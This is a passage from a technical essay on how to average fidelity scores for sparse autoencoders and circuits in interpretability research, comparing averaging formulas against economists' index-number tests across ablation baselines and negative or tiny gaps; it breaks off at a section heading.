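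The differences in scale between layers of GPT-2 small show how concatenation could affect the FVU. Take two layers where the later one's activations are 4.3 times as long and have about 18 times the variance. If the crosscoder leaves 50% of the variance unexplained in the earlier layer and 10% in the later one, the concatenated FVU is 0.12. If the two percentages are swapped, it is 0.48. The mean of ratios is 0.30 in both cases, which is more reasonable if the difference in scale is arbitrary.

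The advice to average only similar scores is cautious, since all three averages lie between the lowest and highest score and so nearly agree when the scores do. In effect, it means reporting scores separately whenever the choice of formula matters. Separate scores are the most informative option, but they don't rank two crosscoders when each does better on some layers. A mean of ratios over layers is the better default for ranking them, although it still depends on which layers the researcher includes. Neighboring layers often carry much the same information, so the score for a crosscoder trained on six late layers and two early ones would mostly reflect the late part of the network.

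## How the reference model and the ablation baseline affect rankings

The fidelity scale runs from the ablation baseline at 0 to the intact model's result at 1, and researchers can change either end. Replacing the intact model with another reference changes only the full gap, while replacing the ablation baseline changes the recovered gap and the full gap by the same amount. When researchers rank several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by score, the ratio of means normally gives the same order after either change. The geometric mean keeps the order when the reference changes but can alter it when the baseline changes. The mean of ratios can alter the order in both cases.

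### Methods that beat each other

Suppose a researcher compares two SAEs, X and Y, directly by dividing one's recovered gap by the other's on each prompt. On two prompts, X recovers 1.25 and 1, while Y recovers 1 and 1.25. The mean of ratios puts whichever SAE is in the numerator 2.5% ahead, as with the two shops that swapped prices. The ratio of means and the geometric mean both give a tie.

Diewert describes Irving Fisher's remedy for formulas that fail the time reversal test in this way. The statistician calculates the index in both directions, takes the reciprocal of the backward result, and then takes the geometric mean of the two numbers. Applied to the mean of ratios, this gives the CSWD formula. X and Y then tie, because √(1.025 × 1/1.025) = 1. No pair of methods can beat each other under CSWD, but three methods can still go round in a circle:

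| Recovered gap | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Relative to Y, X scores 4, 0.5 and 0.5, and the CSWD average of these is 1.085. Y has the same three scores relative to Z, and Z has them relative to X, but in different orders. X therefore beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 8.5%. Such a cycle can occur because CSWD fails the circularity test. The ratio of means and the geometric mean pass that test, and both give a three-way tie here because each method's gaps add up to 7 and multiply to 8.

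Published fidelity scores avoid such contradictions because researchers divide every method's recovered gaps by the same full gaps. Each method gets a single number, and numbers can't form a circle. With the mean of ratios, however, the full gaps can still decide who wins:

| Full gaps on the three prompts | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 10 | **0.433** | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| 10, 5, 5 | 0.333 | **0.433** | 0.400 |
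| 5, 10, 5 | 0.400 | 0.333 | **0.433** |

The recovered gaps are the same in every row, yet each method comes first once. Under the mean of ratios, X's score minus Y's is the average of (aˣ − aʸ)/d, so a given difference in recovered gap has twice the influence on a prompt with half the full gap. The full gaps don't affect the other two rankings. In the ratio of means, every method has the same denominator, the sum of the full gaps, so the ranking depends only on the total recovered gap. The geometric mean of a/d is the geometric mean of a divided by the geometric mean of d, which is also the same for every method, so the ranking depends only on the product of the recovered gaps.

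This assumes that a higher score is better. If researchers instead prefer the score closest to 1, the ranking by ratio of means can also depend on the reference model. Total recovered gaps of 9 and 12 score 0.9 and 1.2 when the total full gap is 10, so the gap of 9 ranks higher. If a different reference model raises the total full gap to 12, the scores become 0.75 and 1, and the gap of 12 ranks higher.

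If one method recovers more than the others on every prompt, it comes first by all three averages, whatever the sizes of the full gaps, as long as they are all positive.

When a circuit is made of SAE features, a researcher can score it against the intact model or against the model with the SAE in place. A third possible reference comes from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. In that paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built dictionaries from labels of the prompts, such as which names appeared and in what order, and used them as a benchmark for SAEs, which learn without labels. If researchers divided each prompt's score by such a dictionary's score and took the mean of the ratios, they might rank the SAEs differently than if they divided by the intact model's score.

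### Reference machines in computer benchmarking

Computer engineers have the same problem when they compare machines. They time several programs on each machine and often divide the times by those of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued in *How not to lie with statistics* that arithmetic means of such normalized results lead to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean.

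Changing the reference can reverse a ranking based on the arithmetic mean of normalized scores. For example, computer A runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds, and computer B runs each in 20 seconds. With A as the reference, B's normalized times are 2 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25, so B looks 25% slower. With B as the reference, A's normalized times are 0.5 and 2, so A looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, and A and B would also tie with a third machine as the reference.

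The ratio of total times also does not depend on the reference. A takes 50 seconds in total and B takes 40, so B is faster whichever machine is the reference. Critics have objected that the geometric mean does not track total running time, and here it does not show B's advantage. Independence from the reference is therefore a good argument against the mean of ratios, but it does not favor the geometric mean over the ratio of means.

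As with time reversal, the parallel with interpretability is closest when one explanation is the reference for another, and looser when the reference is the intact model. The benchmarking literature is also less useful for the ablation baseline, because running times are measured from zero seconds and nobody has to choose that zero.

### Changing the baseline

If a researcher scoring SAEs switches to another kind of ablation, the ablated loss on item i changes by some amount cᵢ. The loss with the SAE in place stays the same, because that run involves no ablation. The full gap and the recovered gap are both measured from the ablated loss, so both change by cᵢ.

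Let C be the sum of all the cᵢ. After the switch, the difference between the ratios of means for X and Y is

(Σaˣ + C)/(Σd + C) − (Σaʸ + C)/(Σd + C) = (Σaˣ − Σaʸ)/(Σd + C).

The numerator no longer contains C, so the SAE that was ahead stays ahead as long as the new summed gap, Σd + C, is positive. The numerator also equals the total loss with Y minus the total loss with X. The ratio of means therefore ranks SAEs exactly as their average losses do, and the baseline affects only how far apart the scores are.

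For the mean of ratios, the difference between X and Y is the average of

(loss with Y − loss with X) / (dᵢ + cᵢ).

The new baseline changes how much each item counts, so it can change which SAE ranks higher unless it multiplies every full gap by the same factor. The geometric mean compares the two SAEs' products of (aᵢ + cᵢ), and adding a constant to each factor can change which product is larger.

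The following losses show a reversal:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2 | 3 |
| With SAE X | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| With SAE Y | 2.3 | 3.05 |
| Zero ablation | 12 | 8 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | 7 |

| | X, zero ablation | Y, zero ablation | X, mean ablation | Y, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | 0.965 | **0.980** | **0.913** | 0.844 |
| Geometric mean | 0.965 | **0.980** | **0.912** | 0.831 |
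| Ratio of means | 0.973 | **0.977** | 0.920 | **0.930** |

X has the lower loss on item 1, by 0.2, and Y has the lower loss on item 2, by 0.25. With zero ablation, the full gaps are 10 and 5, so X's advantage is 0.02 after normalization and Y's is 0.05. With mean ablation, the full gaps are 1 and 4, so X's advantage is 0.2 and Y's is 0.0625. The mean of ratios therefore ranks Y first with zero ablation and X first with mean ablation. The ratio of means ranks Y first with both, because Y raises the total loss by 0.35 and X raises it by 0.4.

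The summed gap is not always positive. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024; preprint), which covers Gemma-7B and other models, reports the loss for a layer-27 attention-output SAE that used almost no dictionary entries. The SAE's output was therefore nearly constant, yet the loss with it in place was 2.429, compared with 2.543 for the intact model. If that constant were the ablation baseline, the full gap would be −0.114, and the ratio of means would rank SAEs backwards, giving the highest score to the SAE with the highest loss.

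### How much the choice of ablation changes the gap

The example's full gaps shrank unevenly, by a factor of 10 on one item and 1.25 on the other. Measurements on GPT-2 small in Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* suggest that real gaps also change unevenly, at least across a model's components. The paper distinguishes two ways ablation harms performance. Ablation deletes information about the current prompt, which is its purpose. It can also cause what the paper calls spoofing, where the replacement value gives later layers false information by making the prompt look like a different one or unlike anything in the training data.

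To reduce spoofing, they use optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They find this constant by gradient descent and prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a smaller gap. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses for the constants it might take, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. Among baselines of this kind, optimal ablation therefore gives the lowest score to an SAE that raises the loss.

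Li and Janson tested attention heads and MLPs on the same task as the disputed 87% circuit. For the median component, the optimal-ablation gap was 11.1% of the zero-ablation gap, 17.7% of the resample-ablation gap and 33.0% of the mean-ablation gap. An SAE that scored 98% against zero ablation on such a component would miss 2% of the zero-ablation gap. That is 18% of the optimal-ablation gap, so the SAE would score 82% against optimal ablation.

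They also ranked the components by the size of their gaps and compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which uses activations from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Multiplying every gap by a common factor would leave the rankings unchanged, so the unequal correlations mean that the choice of ablation changes the components' gaps by different proportions. The baseline is therefore likely to affect close rankings of SAE methods when researchers average scores over components with the mean of ratios.

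### The dispute over zero ablation

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) objected to zero ablation as the baseline for loss recovered. Setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that an SAE can explain the model's behaviour very poorly and still score well. Their own SAE for GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million entries, scored 98.2%, but with it in place, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They consider this compute comparison a more natural measure.

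A commenter raised the same objection in an online discussion of the paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues that introduced gated SAEs, which compute whether a dictionary entry is active separately from how strongly. The paper used loss recovered to compare gated SAEs with standard ones. The commenter guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, although it has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities.

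The authors largely agreed that zero ablation was a poor baseline. They had used it mainly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic, and because it is easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires specifying the text used to compute the mean. But they argued that changing the baseline would not change which SAE did better in their comparison. They also added the underlying losses to the paper so that readers could rescale the scores.

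The defense is correct for the scores that Rajamanoharan and colleagues published, because each is a ratio of means used to compare SAEs at a single site in a model. It would not work for software that computes a ratio for each text and then averages the ratios, or for a mean of ratios over layers. Here, even those averages would probably have favored gated SAEs, which did better at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites the researchers tested in Gemma-7B.

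The objection is much stronger against reading the scores as percentages of understanding. At the MLP output of layer 6 in Gemma-7B, one standard SAE used 0.2 dictionary entries per token on average, so it output the same constant on at least four tokens in five. It still scored 42%. The published losses make it possible to see how the other SAEs would do with this nearly constant one as the baseline. The conversion is

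1 − new score = (1 − old score) × old full gap / new full gap.

The old full gap is 0.234 and the new one is 0.135, so the best standard SAE's score at that site drops from 75% to 57%.

Comparing models by computing power avoids the ablation baseline, but the authors pointed out in the discussion that it requires the losses of smaller models and precise estimates of how loss falls with computing power. The objector replied that smaller models are comparatively cheap and that many model families already include them. The authors expected the measure to be a useful but expensive alternative to loss recovered.

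Makelov and colleagues chose mean ablation for a related test. To check whether an SAE's reconstruction contains everything a task needs, they removed it from the activation and put the average activation in its place. If the reconstruction is complete, this should do as much damage as replacing the whole activation with the average. They scored the result as

1 − |m(mean ablation) − m(removal)| / |m(mean ablation) − m(intact)|,

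where m is the average logit difference. They preferred the mean to zero because it keeps the model closer to its normal operation on the task.

Karvonen and colleagues still use zero ablation to define loss recovered in SAEBench, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to the residual stream, where the objection to it is strongest. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that scores normalized by zero ablation can't be compared with scores normalized by mean ablation. Publishing the intact, ablated and SAE losses alongside the score solves most of this problem, because readers can then convert the score to any other baseline whose loss they know.

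### Why circuits are different

The guarantee for the ratio of means does not extend to circuits. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, so switching to another kind of ablation changes the circuit's result as well as the baseline. The size of the change in the result depends on the circuit, so it does not cancel when two circuits are compared.

Suppose the intact model's logit difference on a prompt is 4, and the fully ablated model's is 0 under both zero and mean ablation. Circuit P contains components that handle general grammar and components that choose the right name. Circuit Q contains only components that choose the name, but it has more of them. Under zero ablation, Q lacks the grammar components it relies on and has a logit difference of 1, while P has 3. Under mean ablation, the average activations make up for those missing components, so Q rises to 3.6 while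 P stays at 3. This reverses the ranking, and no choice of average could have prevented it, because all three averages are equal on a single prompt.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. On this view, P is better at one task and Q at another, and researchers should decide which task they mean before comparing the scores.

A ranking can still be robust to the choice of ablation baseline if one method is far ahead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways to find GPT-2 small's backup heads, the attention heads that take over when others fail. One ranks heads by the effect of ablating each alone, and the other takes combinations of ablated heads into account. The score is the probability that a real backup head ranks above a head that is not one, so guessing would give 0.5. The single-head method scored 0.603 with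 zero ablation, 0.691 with resample ablation, 0.699 with random noise and 0.753 with mean ablation. Those scores span 0.15, but the combined method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with the same four baselines, so it ranked first with all of them.

When a comparison is close, it is sensible to repeat the experiment with another ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments. Because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, the paper repeats these experiments using the average activation over altered prompts instead.

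### A circuit inside an SAE

The choice of reference matters again when a researcher looks for a circuit among an SAE's features. As an earlier example showed, multiplying the SAE's score against the intact model by the circuit's score against the SAE gives the circuit's score against the intact model under the ratio of means and the geometric mean, but not under the mean of ratios. Let d be the full gap on a prompt, a the gap the SAE recovers and b the gap the circuit recovers.

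With the ratio of means, the middle term cancels:

(Σa/Σd) × (Σb/Σa) = Σb/Σd.

The same cancellation occurs with the geometric mean. For the mean of ratios, write f = a/d for the SAE's score and g = b/a for the circuit's score relative to the SAE. Then

mean(b/d) = mean(f) × mean(g) + cov(f, g),

so the product of the two average scores is wrong by the covariance. It is too high if the circuit matches the SAE best on prompts where the SAE does worst, as in the earlier example. It is too low if both do well on the same prompts. If the SAE scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 0.9 and 0.5 relative to the SAE, the product is 0.49 and the direct score is 0.53. A reader who has only the two averages can't tell how large the error is, or even its direction.

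Multiplying published scores also requires the same prompts, performance measure and ablation baseline at both steps. Suppose the gap between the intact model and the baseline is 10 on one prompt, and the SAE recovers 8 of it and the circuit 6. The SAE scores 0.8 relative to the model, and the circuit scores 0.75 relative to the SAE. Their product is 0.6, which is the circuit's score relative to the model. Now suppose the researcher scores the circuit with a baseline 5 closer to the intact model, and the circuit's result stays the same. The model, SAE and circuit are now 5, 3 and 1 from the baseline, so the circuit scores 0.33 relative to the SAE. Multiplying this by the SAE's original 0.8 gives 0.27, which matches neither the circuit's direct score with the old baseline (0.6) nor its direct score with the new one (0.2). Whichever average they use, researchers cannot meaningfully multiply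 an SAE score based on loss and zero ablation by a circuit score based on logit differences and mean ablation.

Marks and colleagues avoided the two-step calculation by adding the SAE's reconstruction error back as an extra part of the network, called an error node. With every error node in place, the model with the SAE behaves exactly like the intact model, so the SAE step scores 1 on every prompt and all three averages multiply correctly. But the circuit can then include uninterpreted error nodes, and its score includes their contribution. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and that the smaller circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. To measure how much the features explain by themselves, a researcher has to leave out the error nodes and score the circuit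 directly against the intact model.

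## Zero scores, negative scores and near-zero gaps

Price statisticians can assume that every number in their formulas is positive. The first test on Levell's list, positivity, requires an index to be positive whenever the prices are. The gaps used to compute fidelity scores, however, can be negative. The recovered gap is negative when an explanation does worse than ablation, and the full gap is negative when ablation improves the model's result. With negative gaps, each of the three averages loses properties that it has for prices.

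### How zero and negative values arise

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question instead of its behaviour on a whole task. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions, and their performance measure was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The baseline was the model's performance on an altered question without the key clue. Three questions about marketing gave these results, with scores calculated from unrounded values:

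| Question | Intact model | Baseline | Circuit | Full gap | Recovered gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | −0.22 | −0.30 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.57 |

On question 3, the circuit did worse than the baseline, so its score is negative. On question 2, the model did better on the altered question than on the original, so the full gap is negative. The circuit did worse than the model there, which would normally give a score below 1, but both gaps are negative, so their ratio is 1.32.

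A wrong answer can still produce a positive full gap. On question 1, the model gave the right option less probability than the average wrong one, but it did even worse on the altered question. In the original study of indirect object identification (IOI), the baseline was zero, so the full gap is negative exactly when GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found 225 such errors in 26,000 IOI test prompts. Errors are much more common on harder tasks. Gemma-2-2B got 38% of 1,119 difficult science questions wrong.

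Circuits often fail to reproduce these errors. Under mean ablation, the published IOI circuit chose the same wrong name as the model on only 15% of the model's errors. On the other 85%, the circuit favored the right name, so its score would be negative with a baseline of zero. Circuits can also favor the wrong answer on prompts the model gets right. Wu and colleagues took a circuit found on one sentence and tested it on another, where GPT-2 small gave plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular ones. The circuit gave singular verbs 0.22 more probability than plural ones.

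A circuit can score zero even if it contains the important components. In a toy model by Niels and Iván, one component does the whole task, while two others cancel out because one always outputs +1 and the other always outputs −1. A circuit with the useful component and only one of the other two performs no better than an empty circuit. Removing the extra component would raise its score from 0 to 1.

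For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the score is negative if the reconstruction raises the loss more than replacing the activations with zeros would. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes loss recovered as ranging from 0 to 1, but Karvonen and colleagues' formula for it allows values below 0 and above 1.

### What happens to the three averages

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, even if the explanation is perfect on 999 other prompts. A negative score can leave the mean with no real value. For example, the geometric mean of 0.5 and −0.5 would be the square root of −0.25. Two negative scores are more dangerous because the result looks plausible. Scores of −0.5 and −0.5 multiply to 0.25, so the formula gives 0.5, as if the explanation had recovered half of the model's behaviour on each prompt.

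The other two averages still give an answer, but it can be misleading. Suppose a model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and −1 on another, with a baseline of zero. Three circuits have a logit difference of 3.2 on the first prompt, for a score of 0.8, and differ only on the second:

| Circuit's logit difference on prompt 2 | Score on prompt 2 | Mean of ratios | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|
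| −1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.15 | 1.23 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.35 | 1.57 |

The mean of ratios falls as the recovered gap rises, so it fails the monotonicity test. The ratio of means passes that part of the test here but fails the mean value test, because it lies outside the range of the two scores in every row. Its weights are the full gaps divided by their sum, here 4/3 and −1/3, and the negative weight means it is no longer an ordinary average.

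Which failure matters more depends on what the score is for. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes, and their benchmark has a separate measure for each. One scores circuits higher for performing the task well, and the other for matching the model, including its mistakes. The mean of ratios ranks the first circuit in the table highest. That circuit matches the model best because it reproduces the error exactly. The ratio of means puts the third circuit first, which performs the task best.

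Sometimes a higher score is worse for both purposes. When ablation lowers the loss, as it did at one site in Gemma-7B, the SAE that does more damage gets the higher score.

The ratio of means can fall far outside the range of the individual scores when positive and negative full gaps nearly cancel. Suppose the full gaps are 4 and −3.9, which add up to 0.1. A circuit with recovered gaps of 3.2 and −2.9 has scores of 0.80 and 0.74, but its ratio of means is 0.3/0.1 = 3. If the second recovered gap is −3.5 instead, the scores are 0.80 and 0.90 and the ratio of means is −3. If the full gaps add up to exactly zero, the ratio of means is undefined.

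A ratio of means can also exceed 1 without cancellation. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, IOI circuits found by the Edge Pruning method scored 1.486 under mean ablation. The model made so few errors that negative gaps can hardly explain this score, so the circuits must really have overshot. The paper reports the score unchanged, along with how often the circuits and the model chose the same name. Its selection rule required circuits to score at least 0.85 on separate data but set no upper limit.

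### Why more prompts may not settle the mean of ratios

Small full gaps cause trouble even if they are all positive. Suppose 1% of prompts have full gaps between 0 and 0.1, spread evenly over that range, and a circuit recovers a gap of 1 on each of them. Its score is then 1/d. Prompts with gaps between 0.01 and 0.1 make up 0.9% of the total and have scores between 10 and 100. They add 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, to the expected mean of ratios. Prompts with gaps between 0.001 and 0.01 are a tenth as common, but their scores are ten times as high, so they add another 0.23. The same is true of every further tenfold step towards zero. In general, the prompts with gaps between ε and 0.1 add

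0.1 × ln(0.1/ε),

which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The mean of ratios therefore has no finite expected value.

Any actual sample still has a finite average, but collecting more prompts does not make it converge. Among n prompts, the smallest gap is typically around 10/n. That prompt's score is around n/10, so it adds about 0.1 to the average whether n is a thousand or a million. The average also tends to rise by about 0.23 each time the sample grows tenfold.

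If full gaps fall on both sides of zero, extreme positive and negative scores partly cancel, but the expected value still does not exist. For example, the ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, and the average of a million draws from it varies as much as a single draw.

It is unclear whether this happens with real circuits. The argument assumes that the circuit's error stays well above zero as the full gap shrinks. Wu and colleagues found that the error tended to shrink too, but too slowly to keep the scores from getting worse. If the error shrank in proportion to the square root of the gap, for example, the mean of ratios would have a finite expected value, but the scores would have infinite variance and ordinary error bars would be misleading. A dataset built from fixed lists of names and templates contains a finite number of prompts, so its true average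 is finite, though a sample may estimate it very poorly.

The available results suggest that the problem is serious outside simple tasks. Wu and Barez averaged the scores of 152 astronomy questions and found that the average still fluctuated widely as they enlarged the circuits. On IOI prompts, the scores mostly stayed between 0 and 1. On one subject–verb agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues measured |1 − f| at 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and at about 80 for a larger one. They treat the small circuit's good result as a coincidence, so for single prompts they also report the worst value among all tested circuits of at least the given size.

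The ratio of means does not have this problem as long as the average full gap is not zero, because its numerator and denominator each converge. Small gaps also have a limited effect on the geometric mean if every score is positive, since a score of 1,000 adds only 6.9 to the sum of the logarithms. The per-token version of explained variance is fairly safe too, because its denominators are rarely close to zero. When activations vary smoothly in more than two dimensions, the reciprocal of the denominator, 1/d, has a finite expected value.

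### Repairs and the tests they break

Researchers have several ways to keep a few prompts from ruining an average, and each one breaks at least one of the economists' tests:

| Repair | Tests it breaks |
|---|---|
| Drop prompts the model gets wrong | Time reversal |
| Drop prompts with full gaps below a cutoff | Time reversal, commensurability |
| Clip scores to the range from 0 to 1 | Monotonicity, proportionality |
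| Raise low scores to a positive floor, then take the geometric mean | Monotonicity, time reversal, circularity |
| Add a constant to the scores before taking logarithms | Time reversal, circularity |
| Use the median | Monotonicity, circularity |
| Use a trimmed mean | Monotonicity, time reversal, circularity |
| Report raw differences | Identity, commensurability |

### Dropping prompts

The part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark that tests where a model stores particular concepts leaves out every example where the model gives a wrong answer to the original input or to an altered version. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies the circuits through which a vector added to a model's activations affects its refusals, so the full gap is the difference between the steered model and the ordinary one. It averages scores over the positions in a response but skips those where both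 models would choose the same next token, which should remove many of the smallest gaps.

Dropping only the examples the model gets wrong leaves small positive gaps, because the right answer may be only slightly ahead of the wrong one. Requiring a minimum gap removes them, but the result then depends on the cutoff. In the example with scores of 1/d, lowering the cutoff to a tenth of its value would raise the mean of ratios by about 0.23. Filtering also breaks time reversal, because a researcher who used the circuit as the reference would drop the examples the circuit gets wrong instead.

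The main objection is that the dropped prompts may be the most informative ones. Under mean ablation, the IOI circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. A researcher who dropped the errors would miss this weakness. The errors were also at least partly systematic. Adding 63 combinations of attention head and token position to the published IOI circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

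Some of the disagreement on errors comes from small margins between the top two answers. On the difficult science questions, one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct answers with margins as small as those of the errors, it matched only 46.7%. On IOI, though, the circuits still did worse on errors than on correct answers with similar margins. Reporting errors separately is therefore better than dropping them.

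### Clipping and flooring

Wu and Barez replaced the usual score with

1 − min(|1 − f|, 1).

A perfect match scores 1, and a circuit that misses the model's result by at least the full gap scores 0. Since |1 − f| = |d − a|/|d|, the sign of the full gap no longer affects the score. Question 2, where the circuit fell short of the model but scored 1.32 because the gap was negative, now scores 0.68. Questions 1 and 3 score 0. Because every score lies between 0 and 1, the average always has a finite expected value.

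This version fails monotonicity by design, since it penalizes overshoot. It also fails proportionality, because a circuit that scores 1.2 on every prompt by the usual formula averages 0.8. The bottom of the scale is less meaningful because very bad results cannot fall below 0 to offset lucky ones, and random circuits averaged about 0.1 to 0.2. If the full gap is 0.03, a circuit that misses by 0.04 scores 0. Clipping limits the influence of such a prompt but still counts it as a complete failure.

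Some evidence suggests that the clipped score measures something useful. For each of 32 sentences on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, Wu and Barez compared the best- and worst-scoring of ten circuits. Switching off the gender-related SAE features they found in each circuit reduced the model's bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst.

Mueller and colleagues chose not to bound their scores, because the best and worst possible values are hard to predict and any bound would lose information. They measure how well circuits match the model by averaging the unclipped |1 − f| over a range of circuit sizes. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also penalizes overshoot without clipping. Its score is 1 − |F(M) − F(C)|/F(M), where F(M) is the model's performance and F(C) the circuit's. This formula is reliable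 only for performance measures that are always positive. If F(M) were −1 and F(C) were 0.5, the score would be 2.5, and a larger error would raise it further.

To compute a geometric mean, researchers can replace zero and negative scores with a small positive floor, but the result depends heavily on the floor they choose. With scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, a floor of 0.01 gives 0.19 and a floor of 0.001 gives 0.09. Improvements below the floor, such as from −5 to −1, do not change the mean.

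### Adding a constant before taking logarithms

A less drastic approach is to add a constant c to every score, take the geometric mean and then subtract c. This works if c is large enough to make every sum positive. For scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the result is 0.18 with c = 0.01, 0.33 with c = 0.1 and 0.48 with c = 1. As c grows, the result approaches the mean of ratios, 0.53. A competing method that scores 0.4 on every prompt gets 0.4 for any c, so it ranks higher with c = 0.1 and lower with c = 1.

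Researchers can instead add the constant to the gaps, so that each score becomes (a + c)/(d + c). This preserves time reversal and circularity, but it breaks commensurability, because c has a unit, and proportionality, because recovering 80% of every gap no longer gives 0.8. Neither version has a natural value for c, so researchers who use one should show that their rankings hold for several values.

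### Medians and trimmed means

Extreme scores barely affect the median. Miller and colleagues plotted medians and quartiles for several ways of testing the IOI circuit. For the test that best represented the published hypothesis, the median was well over 100%, so a few outliers could not explain the overshoot.

The median passes the commensurability test, and with an odd number of positive scores it also passes time reversal, but it fails circularity. If an SAE scores 0.5, 0.8 and 1 on three prompts, and a circuit inside it scores 1, 0.5 and 0.5 relative to the SAE, the medians multiply to 0.4, but the median of the circuit's direct scores (0.5, 0.4 and 0.5) is 0.5.

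Researchers who train AI systems to play video games face a similar choice. They often scale each game's results so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean for such scores. It leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so it uses more of the data than the median and is less sensitive to outliers than the mean.

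Trimming makes sense for fidelity scores if the extreme values come from prompts with tiny full gaps, because scores on those prompts are weak evidence about the circuit. But trimming can hide real failures. If a circuit scores 1 on 80 prompts and −3 on the other 20, the median and the interquartile mean are both 1, while the mean of ratios is 0.2. A researcher should therefore check whether the extreme scores belong to prompts with small gaps before trimming them.

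### Reporting raw differences

Researchers can also report the added loss without dividing it by anything. Delisle and Tan do this for nine models, in which their standard SAEs added between 0.080 and 0.238 nats per prediction. A version that handled the dominant direction separately added less in every model. The improvement was largest in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the added loss fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065. That percentage is also a ratio, but its denominator is an average over about 18,000 predictions and is well above zero.

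Raw differences satisfy additive versions of time reversal and circularity. Swapping the model and the explanation reverses the sign, and differences for successive steps add up. If an SAE adds 0.08 to the loss and a circuit inside it adds another 0.05, the total is 0.13. However, raw differences depend on the unit and have no fixed scale. The standard SAEs added about 0.08 nats in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, but this does not show that they preserved the same share of what each model's activations contribute.

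Errors in opposite directions can still cancel in an average of raw differences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) avoids this by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the model's and is never negative, with zero meaning a perfect match. Wu and colleagues ran into numerical problems with this measure and used differences in probability instead. To provide a scale, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. All 75 of its circuits beat every random set, so the comparison shows they are better than chance but does not rank them.

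## Averaging the explained share or the unexplained share

An explanation that recovers a share f of a model's behaviour leaves 1 − f unexplained, so a score of 0.9 can also be reported as an error of 0.1. Explained variance and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) are such a pair. When a price falls to 0.9 times its old level, nobody would want to average the remaining 0.1, so economists' standard tests don't cover the choice between averaging f and averaging 1 − f.

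A natural requirement is that ranking methods by the average share they explain gives the same order as ranking them by the average share they leave unexplained. The mean of ratios and the ratio of means meet this complement requirement, but the geometric mean does not. Scores here are limited to the range from 0 to 1, because a score above 1 would make the unexplained share negative.

For the mean of ratios, the average of 1 − f is 1 minus the average of f. For the ratio of means, the unexplained gap on each item is d − a, and

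Σ(d − a)/Σd = 1 − Σa/Σd.

In both cases the two averages add up to 1, so the method with the higher explained share always has the lower unexplained share.

Any average that meets the requirement must have this property, provided it returns the common score when all items score the same. Suppose a method's average explained share is c. It ties with a method that scores exactly c on every item, so the two must also tie on unexplained shares. The second method's average unexplained share is 1 − c, so the first method's must be 1 − c as well.

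Economists who measure health inequality have a similar result. They can record the percentage of children who are vaccinated or the percentage who are not. In *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025) prove that an inequality index that always ranks distributions the same way under both descriptions must also give both the same value. Many well-known indices don't rank consistently, including the standard deviation divided by the mean. If two regions of one country have vaccination rates of 90% and 98%, and two regions of another have 50% and 56%, this index is 0.04 for the first country and 0.06 for the second. Using the percentages of unvaccinated children, it is 0.67 and 0.06, so the first country now looks far more unequal.

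### An example where the order reverses

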